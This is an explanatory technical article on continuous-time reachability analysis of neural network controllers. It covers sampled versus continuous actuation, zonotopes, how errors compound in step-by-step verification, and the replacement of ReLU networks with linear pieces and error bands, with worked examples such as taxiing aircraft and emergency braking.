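# Continuous-time reachability analysis of neural network controllers using piecewise linear approximations

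## Neural network controllers, closed loops and reachable sets

A neural network controller is a neural network that takes the current state of a physical system, such as an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway, and outputs a command, such as a steering angle. The command changes the state, which determines the next command, so the controller and the physical system form a *closed loop*. Reachability analysis computes which states the loop can reach from a given set of starting states. If none of the reachable states is dangerous, the loop is safe from every starting state in the set, including those that were never tested.

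Most reachability methods for neural network controllers follow the closed loop from one control update to the next. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) instead treated the controller as acting continuously, and made the problem tractable by replacing the network with simple linear formulas. Their method draws on the analysis of differential equations and the verification of neural networks, whose tools cannot be combined directly.

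### The plant and the network

Control engineers call the physical system the *plant* and describe it with a differential equation:

x' = f(x, u)

Here x is the state, a list of n numbers, u is the control, and x' is the rate at which the state changes. A typical small example comes from Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, who describe the latest round of a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. A spring ties a cart to a wall, and a motor swings a weighted arm inside the cart. Four numbers make up the state: the cart's position x₁ and velocity x₂, and the arm's angle x₃ and angular velocity x₄. They obey

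x₁' = x₂,  x₂' = −x₁ + 0.1 sin(x₃),  x₃' = x₄,  x₄' = u.

The controller sets u = N(x), where N is a feed-forward network: numbers pass through a chain of layers in one direction, with no loops inside. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and then applies a fixed function to every entry of the result. In many controllers that function is the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU,

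ReLU(z) = max(0, z),

which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives about the smallest network possible, max(0, 2x + 1). Its output is zero for x below −1/2 and rises along a straight line of slope 2 above it. A network with k layers of ReLUs computes

h₀ = x,  hᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for i = 1, …, k,  N(x) = Wₖ₊₁hₖ + bₖ₊₁.

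Each ReLU is either off (output zero) or on (output equal to input). Once the on/off pattern is fixed, the network just multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant vector. The graph of N is therefore a surface of flat facets that meet at creases. There can be very many facets. A network with 300 ReLUs, which is small by current standards, has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable on/off patterns, even if actual inputs produce far fewer.

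### Sampled control and continuous actuation

A computer cannot re-evaluate a network at every instant. As Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, point out, a real controller has to update at separate times t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on, and do something in between. The usual choice is to hold the last command constant, which engineers call a zero-order hold. This is *sampled control*, and the time between two updates is the *control period*. The closed loop then reads

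x'(t) = f(x(t), N(x(tₖ)))  for t between tₖ and tₖ₊₁.

Under *continuous actuation* the command equals the network's output for the current state at every instant:

x'(t) = f(x(t), N(x(t))).

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues also call this case "infinite frequency", since it is the limit as the control period shrinks to zero. It is an idealisation, but it is mathematically simpler than sampled control because the right-hand side depends only on the present state, so the loop is an ordinary differential equation in x. Under sampled control, the motion at time t also depends on an older state, x(tₖ).

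The two models can behave differently even in a loop with one state variable. For example, the plant x' = u can be controlled by the two-ReLU network N(x) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which equals −x. Under continuous actuation, the loop is x' = −x, and a state that starts at 1 decays towards zero without reaching it. With a control period of one second, the controller reads x = 1 and holds the command −1, so the state falls linearly to zero at the next update and stays there. With a period of three seconds, the held command carries the state past zero to −2, then 4, then −8, and the loop diverges.

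Both models are in current use. The benchmarks in the 2026 competition specify control periods, such as 0.1 seconds for a cruise controller and 1 second for one of the cart's controllers. One of the four competing tools, immrax, supports only continuous feedback, so Sasaki and colleagues report its results for versions of the benchmarks without the hold.

### Reachable sets

Write ξ(t; x₀, w) for the state at time t of a loop that starts at x₀ and meets a disturbance w along the way, with the disturbance's value always inside some known set W. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, define the *reachable set* at time t, from a set of starting states X₀, as

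R(t) = { ξ(t; x₀, w) : x₀ in X₀, and w(s) in W for every s from 0 to t }.

The reachable set over an interval [0, T] is the union of the sets R(t) for all t in that interval. In the loop x' = −x with starting states between 1 and 2 and no disturbance, R(1) runs from 0.37 to 0.74, while the reachable set over the first second runs from 0.37 to 2. Suppose the states between 0.8 and 0.9 are unsafe. Every trajectory crosses that band, but an analyst who checked only the starting set and R(1) would miss this because neither set touches the band.

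Reachability analysis can also work backward from an unsafe set. The backward reachable set contains the states from which the closed loop could end up in that set, so any starting state outside the backward reachable set is safe.

For most systems of interest, nobody can compute R(t) exactly. This is partly because, as Althoff and colleagues note, for many classes of system, even some with very simple dynamics, no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether a given state is reachable. Tools therefore compute an *over-approximation*, a set S(t) that is guaranteed to contain R(t) but may also contain other states.

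The guarantee carries over from step to step by induction. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives the proof for a discrete-time system. The first computed set is the starting set itself. If the computed set at step k contains every reachable state, and the tool encloses everything that can follow from that set, then the computed set at step k + 1 also contains every reachable state, so errors can only make the sets too large.

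A "safe" verdict can be trusted because R(t) lies inside S(t), so if S(t) never meets the unsafe set, neither does R(t). Computer scientists call a method *sound* when its "safe" verdicts are always true of the model it analyses. The proof covers only that model, so it does not account for wind if the equations leave wind out.

An overlap between S(t) and the unsafe set does not prove that the loop is unsafe. The overlap may contain a state the loop can really reach, or it may consist entirely of states that the approximation added. An "unsafe" verdict based on S(t) alone can therefore be a false alarm, and Xie and Alanwar prefer to label the outcomes PROVEN when there is no overlap and UNKNOWN when there is. A simulated run that enters the unsafe set is a strong hint of danger but not a proof, because a simulator solves the differential equation only approximately. Sasaki and colleagues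 report that CORA, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, therefore re-checks such a run with reachability analysis. Danger can also be proved with an inner-approximation, a set that lies wholly inside the reachable set, if any part of it touches the unsafe set. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) deals with computing such sets. Over-approximations are more common, and progress with them mostly means making them tighter, since the states they add can prevent a proof of safety.

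### Boxes and zonotopes

A tool has to store an infinite set of states using a finite number of numbers. The simplest way is the *box*, which gives each coordinate a lower and an upper limit. A box in n dimensions takes 2n numbers to store and little computation to work with, but it cannot record any relation between coordinates.

A *zonotope* can. It consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ, called generators, and contains every point of the form

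c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ,  with each αᵢ between −1 and 1.

In two dimensions, the centre (0, 0) and the generators (1, 1) and (0.25, −0.25) define a thin slanted rectangle. The first generator stretches the set along the rising diagonal, and the second gives it a little width. The rectangle has corners at (1.25, 0.75), (0.75, 1.25), (−1.25, −0.75) and (−0.75, −1.25), and an area of 2. The smallest box around it runs from −1.25 to 1.25 in both coordinates and has an area of 6.25, so more than two thirds of the box lies outside the rectangle.

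Slanted sets like this one are common because the dynamics tie coordinates together, so a cart that set off faster is also further along. Suppose the unsafe set is a small disc around the point (1, −1). The box contains that point, so an analysis with boxes reports that the system may be unsafe. The zonotope lies well away from it, since reaching (1, −1) would need α₂ = 4, and an analysis with zonotopes proves the same system safe. However, a zonotope requires storing n(p + 1) numbers, six here compared with four for the box, and the list of generators tends to grow as the computation proceeds. A box is a zonotope whose generators all point along the axes.

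### Open-loop verification

A separate line of research, *open-loop verification*, studies the network without the plant. Given a set X of inputs and a set P of bad outputs, the goal is to prove that N(x) lies outside P for every x in X. Sasaki and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every network, but the tools have become good. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a leading tool works. To prove that a quantity is positive over a box of inputs, the tool computes a linear function that is guaranteed to lie below it. If this lower bound is positive over the whole box, the quantity is too. Otherwise the tool splits the box into smaller ones, where linear bounds fit more closely, and repeats the check, processing tens of thousands of sub-boxes in parallel on a graphics processor.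 It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

A verified network can still be part of an unsafe loop. In the one-variable example above, the command from the network −x always pushes the state back towards zero. This desirable open-loop property holds at every control period, including the three-second period at which the loop diverges.

The best-known practical case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers compressed a huge table of turn advisories into 45 ReLU networks, which became a standard benchmark for open-loop verification. One much-studied property requires the network to advise a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) instead analysed the closed loop of networks and aircraft. Even when they assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance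 with each advisory and an intruder that flies in a straight line, their search found, within about a minute, encounters that end in a near mid-air collision. In one encounter, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network advises a turn that takes it back in. A property that only requires a turn cannot rule this out, because whether a turn helps depends on where the aircraft goes next.

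Random testing would have been a weak substitute for the analysis. For encounters in which the two aircraft are also closing vertically, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations each and found an average of 0.07 collisions per batch.

### Why the two kinds of tool do not simply combine

Reachability tools accept differential equations, while network verifiers accept one set of inputs and one set of outputs. Under sampled control, an analyst can alternate between the two, as Harapanahalli and colleagues describe. At each update, the verifier takes the box of possible states and returns a box of possible commands. The reachability tool then runs the plant forward to the next update, allowing any command in that box, and returns a new box of states. Early tools worked in roughly this way, and according to Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods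 in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, the tools' approximation errors often compounded quickly, a problem that grows worse as the controller runs faster.

The routine relies on the command staying constant between updates. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) makes this explicit by treating the command as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero between updates. Under continuous actuation the command keeps changing, so there is no interval over which the routine can analyze the plant separately from the controller.

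Most mature reachability tools for nonlinear systems replace each nonlinear function with a truncated Taylor series and a bound on the remainder. They are poorly suited to the complete equation x' = f(x, N(x)) when N is a ReLU network, because a Taylor series needs derivatives and a ReLU has none at its corner. Each unit that switches within the set under analysis adds a crease where the derivative is undefined.

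The opposite approach, giving the whole loop to the network verifier, has also made progress. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) build a single graph that contains both the network and the plant, and propagate bounds through many time steps at once. They replace the differential equation with an update rule of the form "next state = current state + rate of change × time step", so their proofs apply to the states this rule produces. Extending such a proof to the original equation also requires bounding the rule's error at each step and enclosing the states between steps.

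ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues keep the differential equation but replace the network N with a linear formula on each small region of the state space, adding an interval to cover the formula's error. The reachability tool can handle the resulting equation.

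## How errors build up when the controller is analysed step by step

Three errors can enter a step-by-step analysis. The analysis may replace the differential equation with a simple update formula. It may bound the states and the commands separately, which loses track of which command belongs to which state. It may also round the computed set outward after each step, to a box or to the cells of a grid. A shorter control period affects these errors differently, though papers often group them together as accumulated error. It makes the update formula more accurate and changes the error from separate bounds only moderately. The error from rounding to a grid grows much larger, because rounding happens once per step and there are more steps.

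### Replacing the differential equation with an update formula

The simplest update formula is Euler's method, the rule that Akinwande and colleagues use:

x(t + h) ≈ x(t) + h · f(x(t), u),

It treats the rate of change at the start of a step as if it lasted for the whole step.

The formula can miss some errors, as the example of a taxiing aircraft shows. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second. Its state consists of its distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ, which change at the rates p' = 5 sin θ and θ' = tan φ, where φ is the steering angle. Suppose the aircraft points 10 degrees away from the centre line and the controller holds a steering angle of −19.2 degrees for one second. The heading changes steadily from +10 to −10 degrees, so the aircraft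 drifts outward by 22 centimetres and then returns to its original distance. An analysis that checks only the start and end of the second misses this drift. A single Euler step uses the initial heading throughout, so it puts the aircraft 87 centimetres too far out at the end of the second. Twenty steps of 0.05 seconds reduce that error to 4 centimetres.

The error of one Euler step of size h is usually roughly proportional to h². The number of steps in a fixed time is proportional to 1/h, so the total error is roughly proportional to h.

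Although this error shrinks, it can make the analysis unsound, because an update formula can leave out states that the loop reaches. The other two errors, from separate bounds and outward rounding, only add states to the computed set.

One common way to fix this is to enclose the trajectories between samples as well. *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (2018) calls this the dense-time case, as opposed to the discrete-time case, which covers trajectories only at the time steps. This is routine for linear plants. A matrix exponential gives the exact set at the end of a step, and a conservative discretisation accounts for the time in between, as described in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026).

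The other repair is to keep Euler's formula and demand a safety margin that covers its error. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, do this for teams of robots and platoons of vehicles. They train each controller together with two functions that certify it: a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the goal and must fall over time, and a barrier function, which is positive on safe states and must not drop below zero. Network verifiers work with discrete updates, so Zhou and colleagues check how V changes over one Euler step of length T. They require V to fall faster than the continuous-time condition demands, by a margin of

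½T(L_V L_x + L_V̇)M + L_V ε̂.

Here M is the maximum speed of the state, and the constants L_V, L_x and L_V̇ limit how sharply V, the dynamics and the rate of change of V can change with the state. ε̂ is the error of a neural network used to model the plant. If the discrete check passes with this margin, the condition also holds in continuous time. The barrier function has a margin of the same form.

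As T shrinks, the error from Euler's method vanishes, but the error from the learned plant model remains. Zhou and colleagues measure ε̂ as the largest error on a grid of sample points, so the margin is large enough only if the model's error is no larger between those points.

The margin makes the check fail near the goal. In the loop x' = −x on the interval from 0 to 1, with V(x) = x and an exact plant model, the margin equals T. If V must fall at a rate of at least V/2, the check passes only where x is at least 2T, so it fails below 0.2 for T = 0.1 and below 0.02 for T = 0.01. Some region around the goal always fails, because V is zero at the goal and cannot fall further.

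*Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a related bound to extend a guarantee about a controller's estimate of the state, which at first holds only at the sampling times. If the estimation error is at most r at a sample and grows no faster than L times its own size plus a constant w, then Grönwall's inequality, a standard result on differential equations, limits it to

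r exp(Lτ) + (w/L)(exp(Lτ) − 1)

after a further time τ. With r = 0.1, L = 1 and w = 0.5, the bound rises to 0.163 if the next sample comes after 0.1 seconds, but only to 0.106 if it comes after 0.01 seconds. Frequent sampling helps here too, so the difficulty with fast controllers must come from somewhere else.

### Bounding states and commands separately

Take again the plant x' = u with the controller u = −x, now with a control period of h seconds (at most one) and starting states between −1 and 1. Since the held command moves the state in a straight line, the next sample is exactly

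x + hu = (1 − h)x.

The set of possible states shrinks by the factor 1 − h in every period. Euler's method introduces no error in this example. The same formula would introduce an error if the analyst used it for continuous actuation, where a state that starts at 1 reaches 0.368 after one second but the formula with h = 0.1 gives 0.349. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) draws the same distinction. Its bound on the Euler error compares an exact sampled trajectory with its Euler approximation, and does not show how fast sampled control approaches continuous control.

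Suppose a tool first bounds the commands and then moves the plant forward. If x lies between −r and r, then so does u. The tool adds h times the interval for u to the interval for x, which gives bounds of −(1 + h)r and (1 + h)r on the next state. The upper bound combines the state r with the command r, but the controller gives the command r only at the state −r. The tool ignores the *state-control dependency*, which means that each state receives its own command.

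The computed half-width grows by the factor 1 + h in every period, so the error compounds. After one second, it has grown by a factor of 2 at 1 Hz, 2.59 at 10 Hz and 2.70 at 100 Hz, while the true half-width has shrunk to 0, 0.35 and 0.37 times its starting value. A faster controller makes the error only moderately worse, because the growth per second never exceeds 2.718, the limit of (1 + h)^(1/h) as h approaches 0. The length of the analysis matters far more. After ten seconds at 100 Hz, the computed set is about 21,000 times as wide as the starting set.

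Katz and colleagues' analysis of a taxiing aircraft loses the dependency in this way. Their controller works from camera images, so they train a second network to generate a runway image from a state, and join the two networks into one that maps states to steering angles. They divide the states into a grid of 128 × 128 cells, and a verifier finds the lowest and highest steering angle for each cell. To bound the next heading from above, they combine the highest heading in the cell with the highest steering angle. A working controller steers back when the heading is high, so usually no state in the cell produces this combination.

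Error at one step can also increase the error added at the next, because it enlarges the set of states, and bounds on a network tend to be looser over a larger set. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) gives an example with Polar, a tool that approximates the network by a polynomial in the state plus an interval for the remaining error. The polynomial preserves the dependency on the state, but the interval does not show which error belongs to which state. In the example, the interval grows from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth.

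### Rounding to boxes and cells

Tools round sets to simpler shapes such as boxes because exact sets become too complicated to store, but a box fits a rotated set poorly. Suppose the state circles the origin at one radian per second and the tool draws a new upright box around the set after every step. A square of states stays the same size as it turns, but the box around it grows by a factor of cos h + sin h with each step of h seconds. Over one second, the box grows by a factor of 1.38 with one-second steps, 2.47 with 0.1-second steps and 2.69 with 0.01-second steps. This is called the wrapping effect, and like the error from lost dependency, it multiplies from step to step.

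With a fixed grid, an analyst can compute the possible successors of each cell once and store them in a *cell graph*, whose edges are the moves possible in one step. Since the number of cells is finite, a search of the graph can cover unlimited time. But the grid adds a different kind of error, because the tool has to count every cell that a computed set touches, even if the set barely enters it.

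In the earlier example, x' = u with u = −x, the analysis can keep the dependency between x and u but round the set outward to whole cells of width e after every update. If the set extends n cells to each side of zero, one period of length h shrinks this to (1 − h)n cells. When the shrinkage, hn, is less than one cell, rounding restores the set to n cells on each side. The set therefore stops shrinking once its half-width is below about e/h, which is 10 cells at 10 Hz and 100 cells at 100 Hz.

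The following table gives half-widths after one second, in cells, for a set that starts with a half-width of 100 cells.

| Control rate | True set | Separate bounds only | Rounding only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 0 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| 10 Hz | 34.9 | 259 | 37 | 264 |
| 100 Hz | 36.6 | 270 | 99 | 363 |

At 100 Hz, rounding alone cancels almost all of the controller's effect. If the tool also bounds states and commands separately, those bounds then enlarge every cell that rounding added, so the two errors compound.

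Finer cells reduce the error but require more computation. *Towards optimal space-time discretization for reachable sets of nonlinear control systems* (Rieger and Wawryk, 2023) bounds the distance between true reachable sets and the sets that Euler's method produces on a grid, for a broad class of nonlinear systems. The part of the bound due to Euler's method is proportional to the time step h, and the part due to the grid is proportional to the cell width divided by h. For both parts to shrink at the same rate, the cell width must be proportional to h². Halving the time step then requires four times as many cells along each axis, or 16 times as many in total for a system with two state variables.

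A theorem in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems* (2008) leads to the same rule for systems whose trajectories converge towards one another. For x' = −x with rounding to the nearest grid point, the theorem guarantees a precision of half a cell divided by 1 − exp(−h), where h is the time step. This is about 0.8 cells when h is one second and about 50 cells when h is 0.01 seconds.

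### Merging control steps into one network query

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) try to reduce both the lost dependency and the rounding. They change Katz and colleagues' method in two ways, which they call composition and unrolling.

Composition joins the plant's update rule to the network, so that a single query goes from the current state to the next. One version adds the update rule to the network as an extra layer and uses a verifier to bound the next state. This failed on the taxiing aircraft because the verifier's first rough bounds on the steering angle were so wide that the angle's tangent was unbounded. Cai and colleagues instead used nnenum, a tool that computes the exact outputs of a ReLU network and keeps their relation to the inputs. They then passed the result through a linear approximation of the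 plant, with a bound on the approximation's error.

Unrolling links several copies of this combined network in sequence, one for each control period, and rounds to cells only at the end. The tool must still compute the sets at the intermediate steps to check that they are safe, but it does not round them before continuing.

In the taxiing results at 1 Hz, Katz and colleagues' method finds 18 possible successor cells after one step from one starting cell, and composition reduces this to 13. After two steps, the counts are 55 for the original method, 40 with composition and 25 with composition and two-step unrolling. In a longer analysis, which starts within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of the right heading, the reachable set settles at 661, 383 and 240 cells respectively. Most of the improvement in that run comes from composition, as one would expect at 1 Hz, because the aircraft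 moves a good distance between roundings.

The control rate becomes decisive in the second test, an emergency braking system. A car approaches a stopped vehicle and must halt before the distance between them reaches zero. The controller again works from generated camera images. The state consists of the distance, up to 60 metres, and the car's speed, up to 30 metres per second. Cai and colleagues divide this state space into 100 × 100 cells. They run 5,000 simulations from each cell to find cells that are certainly not safe, then search backward through the cell graph to find cells they can prove safe. The table gives the number of cells in each category. Its rows follow the paper's main text because the appendix swaps the labels for 5 Hz and 20 Hz.

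| Control rate | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, 1 step per query | Proved safe, 2 steps | Proved safe, 3 steps | Undecided with 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 Hz | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 Hz | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

The 20 Hz controller drives slightly better than the 5 Hz one, with fewer unsafe cells in simulation, but it is much harder to verify. The undecided share is 38.7% at 20 Hz and 3.5% at 5 Hz. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues also found that higher rates made the taxiing aircraft harder to verify, and at 100 Hz they could prove nothing safe with their fixed-rate analysis.

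At 20 Hz with one step per query, Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe, even the one with the greatest distance and the lowest speed. A car in that cell is at least 59.4 metres from the obstacle and moves at no more than 0.3 metres per second, so it travels at most 1.5 centimetres in a 0.05-second control period. That is enough to reach the next cell, and rounding then adds that cell's full 60-centimetre length to the computed set. Rounding also restores the full range of speeds, so the analysis loses the effect of braking. The computed set advances one cell per period and reaches the obstacle after about five seconds, by which time the real car could have travelled at most 1.5 metres.

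The time between roundings explains nearly all of the variation in the table. Two steps at 20 Hz and one step at 10 Hz both leave 0.1 seconds between roundings, and they prove 384 and 390 cells safe. With 0.2 seconds, two steps at 10 Hz prove 2,892 cells safe and one step at 5 Hz proves 2,859. Across all nine results, the count rises with this interval, from zero at 0.05 seconds to 6,035 at 0.6 seconds. The network seems to matter little. Cai and colleagues replaced the controller and image generator with much larger ones that contain transformer layers, and the counts for one, two and three steps at 10 Hz were 390, 2,890 and 5,707, almost the same as before.

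Longer chains would presumably prove more, but they take much longer to compute. Each copy of the network adds both layers and inputs, because every control period brings a new camera image with its own random variation. For the taxiing aircraft, going from one step to two raised the total computing time from 51 hours to 3,955, and Cai and colleagues did not attempt three. The increase is slower for the braking system, from 125 GPU-hours for one step at 10 Hz to 374 for three, because its verifier computes bounds rather than exact outputs. They still found it impractical to go beyond three steps.

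Other work on merging steps runs into the same limit. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) suggested computing the set after n steps in one go, to stop errors from accumulating. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) calls this "symbolic" analysis, in contrast to step-by-step "concrete" analysis, and names scalability as its key challenge. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) computes exact sets whose complexity grows with the number of ReLUs that can switch, counted over all time steps. To cap that number, it replaces the exact graph of some ReLUs with a triangle that contains it, which loses some accuracy.

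An analyst can also merge only some of the steps. *TTT* (2024) automates the choice of steps for a given computing budget and matches the accuracy of earlier hand-tuned schedules in 20 to 70% less time. However, a chain that covers one second at 100 Hz still needs a hundred copies of the network.

### What continuous time removes

Continuous actuation has no control updates, so the analyst can choose the *analysis step*, the time that one reachability computation covers before the tool simplifies its result. In the one-variable example the loop becomes x' = −x, and an analysis step of one second shrinks the set by a factor of 0.37. If the half-width is rounded up to whole cells after each step, it falls from 100 cells to 37, then 14, 6, 3, 2 and 1, where it stays. Under sampled control at 100 Hz, with rounding at every update, the half-width never falls below 99 cells.

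Continuous-time analysis rounds once per analysis step instead of at every control update. The improvement comes entirely from this longer interval between roundings. With an analysis step of 0.01 seconds, the set for the continuous loop would not shrink below 100 cells either.

The linear formulas of ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues preserve the dependency between state and control because they make the command change with the state. Continuous actuation alone does not preserve it, since a tool could still allow any command from a fixed box throughout the analysis step. The formulas also limit how long the analysis step can usefully be, because the states travel further in a longer step and each formula must then fit the network over a larger region.

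## Replacing the network with linear pieces and an error band

A *linear piece* stands in for the network on one region of the state space. It has the form Kx + b, where K is a matrix and b a constant vector. It comes with an *error band* U, an interval wide enough to cover the difference between the piece and the network:

N(x) lies in Kx + b + U  for every x in the region.

If the network outputs several commands, U is a box with one interval for each. Substituting this for the network turns the closed loop into

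x'(t) = f(x(t), Kx(t) + b + w(t)),  with w(t) in U at every time t.

The equation no longer contains the network. The plant f is unchanged, and w is a kind of disturbance that reachability tools already accept.

### Why a disturbance can cover the network

The new equation has every true trajectory among its solutions. Take a trajectory x(t) of the original loop, over a stretch of time in which it stays inside the region, and set

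w(t) = N(x(t)) − Kx(t) − b.

The inclusion guarantees that w(t) is always in U. With this w, the new equation becomes x' = f(x, N(x)), which x(t) satisfies. An analysis that allows every w with values in U therefore covers x(t), without having to identify its w. Asarin, Dang and Girard (2007), in *Hybridization methods for the analysis of nonlinear systems*, prove the same for trajectories that pass through many regions, each with its own simple model, provided that a trajectory crosses only finitely many borders in finite time.

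The disturbance w must be free to change over time, because the error changes as the state moves. Holding w constant could leave out reachable states. *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021) proves that, for linear systems, holding it constant yields an inner-approximation of the reachable set. The omitted states can be far from the included ones. For example, suppose a weight on a spring obeys x'' = −x + w and starts at rest at zero. With any constant w between −1 and 1, the weight is back at zero after 2π seconds, but if w is −1 for the first half of that time and 1 for the second, the weight ends up 4 units away.

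The disturbance can also cover network inputs that are not part of the state. For the taxiing aircraft, the generated camera image depends on the aircraft's position and heading and on a pair of numbers z, each between −0.8 and 0.8, that represent variation in the surroundings. If U contains N(x, z) − Kx − b for every state x in the region and every allowed z, the argument above still holds however z changes over time. In the simplest case, where z shifts the command by at most 0.05 in either direction, the band grows by 0.05 on each side.

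This generality adds behaviour that the real loop cannot produce. Daylight changes slowly, but the analysis allows a disturbance that jumps between the two ends of U many times a second. When the network's output depends only on the state, the error is the same each time the loop returns to a given state, but the analysis allows it to differ between visits.

A linear piece suits the taxiing aircraft well. Its network estimates the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ, and a fixed rule, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, converts the estimates into a steering angle. If the estimates were perfect, this rule would be a single linear piece for the whole state space, with no error band. The local pieces and their bands are needed only because the estimation errors vary with the state and the image.

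### A worked example

Consider the network

N(x) = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1).

The network's output is −x for states between −1 and 1, and saturates at 1 below that range and at −1 above it. On the region from 0.5 to 1.5, the output falls from −0.5 to −1 as x rises to 1, then stays at −1. The linear piece −0.5x − 0.375 with a band of ±0.125 encloses it. The network's output is 0.125 above the line at x = 0.5, 0.125 below it at x = 1 and 0.125 above it at x = 1.5. By a classical theorem of Chebyshev, no other line has a narrower band, because the largest errors are equal in size and alternate in sign at three points.

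An analysis that bounds the command separately from the state would use the output interval, from −1 to −0.5. This interval is also a linear piece, with K = 0, b = −0.75 and a band of ±0.25. The sloped piece halves that band and gives higher states a more negative command, which brings the trajectories closer together. The following table shows the effect for the plant x' = u with starting states between 0.9 and 1.1.

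| Command allowed at state x | States after 0.4 seconds | Width |
|---|---|---|
| N(x) exactly | 0.603 to 0.741 | 0.138 |
| −0.5x − 0.375 ± 0.125 | 0.556 to 0.810 | 0.254 |
| anything from −1 to −0.5 | 0.500 to 0.900 | 0.400 |

### Exact pieces of a ReLU network

A ReLU network is already piecewise linear, so we can find its pieces and use them with no error band. The example above has three pieces, two of which intersect the region from 0.5 to 1.5. Each piece corresponds to one on/off pattern of the ReLUs, and its region is a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides.

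Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems*, work through the network layer by layer and consider all 2ⁿ on/off patterns for each layer of n units. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, instead start from a single polyhedron and solve small linear programs to find which ReLUs form its sides. Switching the ReLUs that form a side gives the linear formula for the neighbouring polyhedron, and the search continues until the polyhedra fill the input set. If the computation stops early, the pieces found so far are still correct.

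The number of pieces decides whether this is practical. With m ReLUs in a single layer and n inputs, the exact maximum is

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. For 20 ReLUs this gives 211 pieces with two inputs and 6,196 with four. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, prove an upper bound for networks with several layers. For two inputs and two layers of ten ReLUs, their bound is 3,136, far below the 2²⁰ (about a million) conceivable on/off patterns. Vincent and Schwager counted 166 pieces in a randomly initialised network of this shape. In a trained network with two layers of 20, they found 248, where the bound is 44,521.

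Typical networks have far fewer pieces than the worst case. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains that researchers obtain large lower bounds on the maximum number of pieces by carefully choosing weights that create many of them. According to *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), the average number of pieces along a line through the input space is proportional to the number of neurons and the length of the line.

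The count still grows quickly with the number of inputs. Vincent and Schwager give Nⁿ as a rough guide for a network with N neurons and n inputs. With 300 neurons, this is 90,000 for two inputs and 8.1 billion for four. An exact treatment of the taxiing aircraft would need four inputs if it included the two numbers that vary the image.

Vincent and Schwager analysed a two-input version of the taxiing aircraft. They combined the image generator, the controller and a learned 5 Hz model of the aircraft's motion into one network, and restricted it to states within 5 metres of the centre line and 15 degrees of the correct heading. Over this region, the network had 93,298 linear pieces, which took 44 hours to find. Because the network maps each state directly to the state 0.2 seconds later, the analysis never has to follow a trajectory across a boundary between two pieces.

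In continuous time, a set of states that straddles the crease between two linear pieces must be cut along it. Asarin and colleagues report that the intersections of sets with creases take a lot of computation, especially in high dimensions. *Reachability analysis for piecewise affine systems with neural network-based controllers* (2024) uses mixed-integer linear programming, in which a solver can search over the on/off choices without listing every piece first. This produces over-approximations of the reachable sets, but it doesn't produce a short list of linear formulas to pass to a differential-equation tool.

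### Pieces fitted to samples

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues fit their pieces by linear regression. For each cell of a grid on the state space, they simulate the system from random states in the cell and draw a region around the start and end points. They enlarge this *abstraction region* by a safety margin because the simulations may have missed the most extreme trajectories. They then fit the network's outputs in the region to get K and b. The smallest and largest differences between the network and the fitted line are the ends of U.

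This takes little more computation than running the network many times. The number of ReLUs that switch and the type of network do not matter. It also avoids the cuts along creases. The abstraction regions of neighbouring cells overlap, so a single piece can be used for a whole analysis step, even when trajectories leave the cell where they started.

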